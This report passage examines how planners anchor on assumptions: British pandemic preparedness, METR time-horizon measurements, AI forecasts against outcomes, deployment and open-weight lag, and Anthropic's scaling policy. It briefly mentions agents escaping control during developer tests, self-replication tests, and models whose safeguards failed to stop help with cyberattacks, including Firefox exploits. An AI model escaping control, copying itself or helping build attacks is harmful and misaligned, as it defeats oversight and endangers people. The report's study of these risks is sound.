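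Britain clearly meets the first three conditions for anchoring set out at the start of this report. The 2011 strategy records the assumption that spread was unstoppable, the agency's 2005 findings on SARS contradicted it for at least one disease, and the department left the strategy unchanged for the rest of the decade. On the fourth condition, a shortage of money and staff probably explains much of the unfinished work from Cygnus, which mostly concerned a plan officials already accepted. The shortage does not explain well why officials failed to question the assumption itself, since a briefing paper on South Korea would have cost very little.

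### The new plans

The UK Government accepted in its response to the inquiry that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. It had already changed its risk assessment by 2022 to describe a pandemic caused by a new pathogen, without assuming how it would spread, as shown in the version the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The 2011 strategy was more than 14 years old when the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced it in March 2026. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* reports that the plans include expanding the ability to offer testing to the whole population.

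The government tested its preparations in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, on three days in September and October 2025. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the imaginary disease was a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants had to respond to its emergence and try to contain it, which had not been possible in Cygnus. The choice of virus also made it harder to fall back on plans for influenza or Covid-19. But Pegasus used a single disease, and a simulation can't show whether laboratories could test millions of people.

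Local services had already reported problems. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services and councils, complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources after a smaller preparatory exercise. Only eight of these forums had taken part in Cygnus.

The government planned a final phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. Hallett had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after participants practised containing the virus.

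## How have forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened?

British officials could base the chance of a pandemic on a century of past ones, but people who plan for AI have only a few years of data, and their tests repeatedly stop being useful as models reach the top scores. Still, since 2021 forecasters have made enough predictions with specific dates to compare with what happened. Most underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, while some expected the larger consequences too early.

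### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and one of the eight-hour tasks was to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then had AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as a command line, try each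 task about eight times, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success.

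OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. Horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were four to six times shorter, or about 20 minutes for o3. Because the curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical, o3 would also succeed about one time in five on tasks of around nine hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

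An agent's time horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon could therefore mean 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer could score every task, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks.

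### Why there is more than one doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gave these doubling times:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
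|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If growth did speed up, a line fitted to all models since 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one and understates the current rate. A line fitted only to models since 2024 avoids that problem but includes few models, so one unusual result can tilt it. METR gave no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

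The choice of tasks also affects the trend line. On the revised set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line steeper although the models had not changed.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks get barely more difficult for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons passed through this easier range as they rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration. It can't account for all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes, which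 implies a doubling time of under four months. That comparison is rough, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 per cent, so testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that to find it. If a model completes most of the longest tasks available, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, Fox warned in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers were losing their ability to measure horizons, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. Above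 16 hours, planners can tell that a horizon is long but not whether horizons are still doubling at the same rate.

### How far can AI move between reviews?

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every d days and an organisation reviews its plan every R days. Between one review and the next, the measure grows by a factor of:

2^(R/d)

With METR's doubling times, this gives:

| Time between reviews | d = 207 days | d = 131 days | d = 89 days |
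|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| One year | 3.4 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| Two years | 12 times | 48 times | 295 times |

If an organisation wrote its plan when the best agents had a one-hour horizon, two years later it would face agents with a 12-hour horizon at the slowest of these rates and a 295-hour horizon, or more than seven working weeks, at the fastest. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters much more when reviews are far apart, because the horizons at the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about 2 after six months and about 25 after two years. To keep the horizon from growing more than fourfold between reviews, the organisation would need to review its plan every two doubling times, which is about 14 months at the slowest rate and 6 months at the fastest.

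These figures show how out of date a plan can become, but they do not predict harm. A bank's rule that two employees must approve every large transfer might work just as well after eight doublings. Harm also depends on who can use the models, what they want to do and how good the defences are, and defenders can use the same models. A horizon 12 times as long does not make an agent 12 times as dangerous, because equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. The largest figures also depend on a trend fitted to about two years of data continuing for another two, to tasks far longer than METR can measure. The calculation is most useful for a plan that relies on AI being unable to do something, because it suggests how soon to check whether that is still true.

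### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a test of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. Forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50 per cent.

Recent forecasters have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with the results. The forecasts covered tests including LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

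| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (the panel) | 33% on one problem set |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

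The two LiveCodeBench Pro results differ, so the size of the panel's error is uncertain, but both are far above the forecasts.

Todd thinks he was too slow partly because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a forecaster starts from a one-hour horizon and looks a year ahead, the old trend implies 3.4 hours, the new one implies 17, and the midpoint on a scale of doublings is 7.6. If the new trend then continues, the midpoint forecast is too low by more than half. Choosing the midpoint is a sensible hedge for someone who considers both trends equally likely, so this error does not by itself show anchoring. It would become anchoring if the forecaster stayed at the midpoint as more results matched the faster trend. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

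People who work on these measurements have also been surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that month-old forecasts for 2026 already felt "much too conservative". The older trend had implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, which tests how well models use ordinary computer programs (forecast 60 per cent, result 72.6 per cent), and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises (forecast 62 per cent, result 82 per cent).

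The direction of the error can also depend on what people forecast. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. Between 2025 and 2026, the site's expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later, while test scores were beating expectations. An expected date tends to move later when the event hasn't happened, because each month that passes rules out the earliest possibilities.

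### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people predicted too much too soon. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false. The paper also records a forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize, and no o-series model solved one. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. If the proof holds, the researchers' median estimate was about 28 years too late, while the forecaster was too early by less than a year.

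The best-documented forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

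In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, reached 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 per cent. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario described, but revenue was slightly ahead. The scenario's authors admitted that their published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace on a corrected version.

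The authors used the 65 per cent figure to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

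The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the scores are averaged. They averaged over categories because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all the predictions would have given 75 per cent. Treating 2027 as their forecast is also slightly unfair. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and his median was later.

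### A forecast that moved both ways

The same group then changed its mind several times:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts fully automated coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
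| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed much of the December delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo said at the time that events were moving "somewhat slower" than the scenario, The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April, newer models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

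After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. No test can check this judgement, but it brings the forecast forward by nearly five months if time horizons double every 89 days, and by nearly eleven if they double every 207. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, and they switched to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

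### The METR report of November 2026

The November revision followed METR's 5 November report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, judged by scores on well-specified tests. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.

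METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Early in the year, they had graded the scenario as too fast on this point. They use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

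If the pace of progress doubles, the doubling time halves. This squares the growth factor between reviews, so an organisation that expected a fourfold change would face a sixteenfold one. But METR's estimate covers one company's test scores, and nobody has shown that time horizons sped up by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise a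 steady pace.

Several well-known researchers changed their forecasts or gave new warnings that month. AI Futures called the acceleration "very unexpected". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mother Jones notes that many of those giving these warnings belong to a small community, most of whose members still expect the worst risks to be years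 away.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Forecasters who agree on the test scores can disagree about what follows from them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. Someone can accept the first and doubt the other two.

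Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's report measures how fast AI research is moving. Sceptics have long argued that superintelligence also requires data from other fields, which might be slow to collect, and METR found nothing that bears on that argument. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, the pace depends on how fast that supply grows, as well as on how good the models are.

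Forecasters had already disagreed about the cause of the fast trend. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed it to companies spending a larger share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can't grow forever, so the article predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The METR report suggests otherwise, at least for Anthropic, but progress could still slow in 2027. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

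The new forecasts may be an overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues found that individual professional economic forecasters tend to overreact to news, and a group that moved its dates back by years in December and forward again by November may have done the same. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks many people were late to accept what the companies had been saying about their own progress and are now catching up. Yet he is more cautious than the AI Futures group. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and advises against plans that work only if events move quickly or only if they move slowly.

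Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that will soon be due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* aims to define "powerful AI" precisely enough to judge the result. Its author thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

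## How fast did developers expect AI systems to be deployed?

People can correctly forecast what AI models will be able to do and still misjudge how soon anyone will use them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, outsiders then needed more than a year to match it with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In 2026, more than three-quarters of American firms still did not use AI.

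Developers have made assumptions about how quickly a company builds a capability, releases it, and loses its lead to people who copy it, and about how quickly organisations adopt it. They have underestimated some of these speeds and overestimated others. The speeds also affect how long institutions have to prepare for different threats. A hospital that fears hackers with freely available models has until someone copies the best closed ones, but a trade union that fears job losses has until employers adopt AI, which may take much longer.

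### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible prose, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce propaganda and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this staged release as an attempt to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company used the gaps between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

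By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. Still, nobody had publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2 by August, so OpenAI had gained at least six months by holding its own back.

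OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, from November, reports a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August scored 6.72, so OpenAI thought publishing the full model would add little risk. Another of OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

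It is hard to say whether delaying GPT-2's release helped. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved. The company also admitted that it could not know about every threat.

OpenAI had not finished the defensive work either. In August it had estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI released the model anyway and recommended combining detectors with human judgement. Nine months was too short to solve this problem, and OpenAI could not have kept the model scarce for much longer because other groups had begun to publish larger ones. It still kept to its original schedule, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

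The method can also fail much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the leak, notes that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

### Iterative deployment

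OpenAI kept GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. This allowed the company to watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access, which it could not do if people downloaded the model. It also made it practical to release models earlier and learn from how customers used them. OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and correcting each one's faults as they appear. The company has argued that people and institutions adapt better to many small changes than to a single large change, and that no laboratory can foresee everything the public will do with a system.

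The argument depends on harms appearing and being fixed before the next release. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model every six months, takes two months to notice a new kind of fraud and takes another three to block it, which leaves a month to spare. If competition cuts the gap between releases to four months, fraudsters will have the stronger model before the developer has blocked the fraud committed with the weaker one. Some harms take longer to appear. If a chatbot gradually makes students worse at writing, their teachers may not be sure of it until several models later.

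People outside an AI company can adapt only to what it releases. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the much stronger GPT-4 had already existed inside the company for about three months.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI expected little from the launch of ChatGPT. According to a press account quoted in Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Some of those who did know set up a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. According to some estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), the figure reached 100 million in January.

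Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, later told the technology podcast BG2Pod that the service was free at first because OpenAI meant it as a demonstration and planned to wind it down after a month. *The race to dominate A.I.* (Weise and Metz, 2023) reports that staff called it a "low key research preview" and that researchers were concentrating on more advanced systems. Much of this evidence comes from recollections, and people may enjoy describing a success as an accident. But the accounts agree, and OpenAI has never claimed to have foreseen the demand. It discussed its surprise in a 2025 episode of its own podcast, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*.

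OpenAI's staff had misjudged how many people would want the product, not how good the model was. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an earlier model in that series as available to developers from March 2022. Programmers had been able to use similar technology for eight months before ChatGPT's release without it attracting wide attention, so the staff had some reason to think a chat window would make little difference. They were badly wrong, but they were not anchored in the sense used for the French army or the British health department, because they had no good evidence beforehand that a chatbot could spread so fast.

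Competitors soon changed their plans. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, Google declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. Bard came out in March 2023. Weise and Metz quote an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later. In *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, published by the AI Now Institute, a policy-research group, its director Sarah Myers West described the competition as "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were selling products before anyone understood how they behaved.

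The Microsoft executive relied on the same idea as iterative deployment, that a company can release a product and fix its problems later. But OpenAI had justified that idea as a way to give society time to adapt. Its rivals now saw waiting as the greater risk, and a company that spent another six months on testing could no longer assume it would still be among the first to release.

### Plans and results in 2025 and 2026

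By 2025, companies had much more experience of demand, but their plans still overestimated it in some cases and underestimated it in others. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

An annualised rate is what a year's growth would be if one quarter's pace continued. The growth within the quarter is the fourth root of the yearly figure:

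planned: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times

actual: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times

Demand at the end of March was therefore about 1.7 times what the plan allowed for. That is a serious shortfall for a company that has to order computing power well in advance, but it is much smaller than comparing 80 with 10 suggests. If the same pace had lasted all year, demand would have been eight times the plan.

By contrast, ChatGPT grew more slowly than OpenAI had planned, nearing one billion weekly users about seven months late. Even so, Turley told BG2Pod that about 10 per cent of the world was using OpenAI's products, so the plan had been extremely ambitious. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected.

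These results are compatible. Anthropic's revenue can grow quickly if existing customers use its models more, for example when programmers run several agents all day. OpenAI needed hundreds of millions of new weekly users. Zuckerberg was comparing agents with his own expectations, which may have been higher than most people's.

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same question in a Census Bureau survey. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. New technologies often spread faster once they become familiar, so the date could easily come sooner. But the survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a bakery that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated a department. METR's doubling times imply that the best models' time horizon would grow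 by a factor of two to seven over eight months. An organisation that judged progress in AI by how many of its competitors used it would have seen hardly any of this growth.

### Does restricting access buy time?

After a developer builds a leading closed model, others eventually build an open-weight model that is about as good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats this delay as time for cyber defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

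Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

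How far open models lag depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Open models did relatively better on public questions, perhaps because their developers had trained them on similar material. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field.

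| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many subjects | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter comparison |
| *How far behind are open models* | Many subjects, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Many subjects, private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, models up to June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
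| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considered this second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

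The studies disagree about whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. The studies may disagree because they used different tests. AISI's 2026 figure is also based on only two open models.

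All these estimates measure past lags. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on some test in February and a new one scores 80 in April. An open model then scores 50 in June, so the measured lag is four months. Nobody can know in June when an open model will reach 80. If that takes until the following February, the lag for that jump will be ten months. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI similarly warned that its results could not predict whether open models would soon repeat those jumps.

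Later tests suggest that open models had not repeated those jumps by the summer. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. It outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

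How much time a developer gains by holding back a model depends on how others catch up. Some train their own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. They can't start until they have access to the stronger model, so a three-month delay would set them back by about three months. Others reach the same ability through their own research, as several groups did with GPT-2, and a delay barely affects them. Developers rarely know which kind of rival is closest to catching up.

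Defenders also have to finish their work before open models catch up. If a hospital group needs nine months to replace its vulnerable systems and open models catch up in six, the group will be exposed for three months. If the lag is ten months, as some of the private tests suggest, the group will replace them in time. A planner who only averaged the published estimates might miss that difference.

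### How slowly does society adopt AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most of AI's effects will arrive over decades. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which has its own pace. With electricity, for example, factory owners gained little by simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

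Narayanan's slides of the same title apply this to programming. Researchers build a language model, then a company turns it into a code editor. Early users make simple apps with it, and much later people might get used to having software made just for them. A test score measures only the first step, not whether the editor is useful or whether a bank will reorganise its software department around it. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow the process further.

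The Census figures fit this account fairly well. ChatGPT fits it less well because people could try it immediately on devices they already owned. However, trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual, at least at first, but disputes what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this. Slow change can still be unprecedented. If AI came to do nearly all intellectual work over forty years, the comparison with electricity would have been right about the pace but wrong about the result.

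A more practical difficulty is that some threats need hardly any adoption:

| Threat | Who has to use AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Many employers | Adoption across the economy |
| A fault in a system that many hospitals rely on | Those hospitals | Adoption in medicine |
| Cyberattacks using a closed model | One group with access | The model's release |
| Cyberattacks using an open-weight model | One group with enough computing power | Copying |
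| Agents that escape control during a company's own tests | The developer | Building the model |

AI that speeds up AI research belongs with the last of these. Anthropic's staff used its models in their own work without having to wait for banks or hospitals to adopt them, and METR guessed that AI had caused most of the company's recent acceleration. Slow adoption could still limit what a very capable model does to the wider economy, so the argument holds for the first two threats but has little bearing on the other three.

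Slow adoption can even increase the danger from cyberattacks, because defenders are usually large organisations and attackers need not be. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about how much AI helps defenders. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can then stop millions of others, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach in 2026. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

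A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports Papadatos on at least one point. When programmers repair a security flaw in the Firefox web browser, the repair can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used such repairs to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

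## How do AI developers write assumptions about speed into their safety policies?

A company training a frontier model has to plan its safeguards before it knows what the model will be able to do. Many developers now do this through a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

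Safety frameworks rarely predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. Their assumptions about speed are in their rules for how often a company tests its models, how much margin it leaves, and what it does if its safeguards are late. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, so we can see which of these assumptions lasted.

### The if-then design of 2023

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as one that kills thousands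 of people. It would also reach level 3 if it passed half of the tests that checked whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

Before training a level-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. It could release the model only if experts tried to get dangerous help from it and failed. These rules assumed that tests could show when a model had reached a threshold, and that Anthropic could build the safeguards by then. The company expected the level-3 rules to matter within a year or two. This was a good forecast, since Anthropic activated level-3 safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025.

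Anthropic left level 4 and above almost blank because it thought that rules written in 2023 for much stronger models would soon be wrong. It promised to define level 4 before it trained any level-3 model, and to define each higher level in the same way. This is a sensible way to avoid anchoring on an early guess, but it assumes that models reach the levels one at a time, with enough time in between to write the next rules.

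Anthropic had to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The three-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. By relying on these two triggers, Anthropic assumed that danger grows fairly smoothly with things a company can measure.

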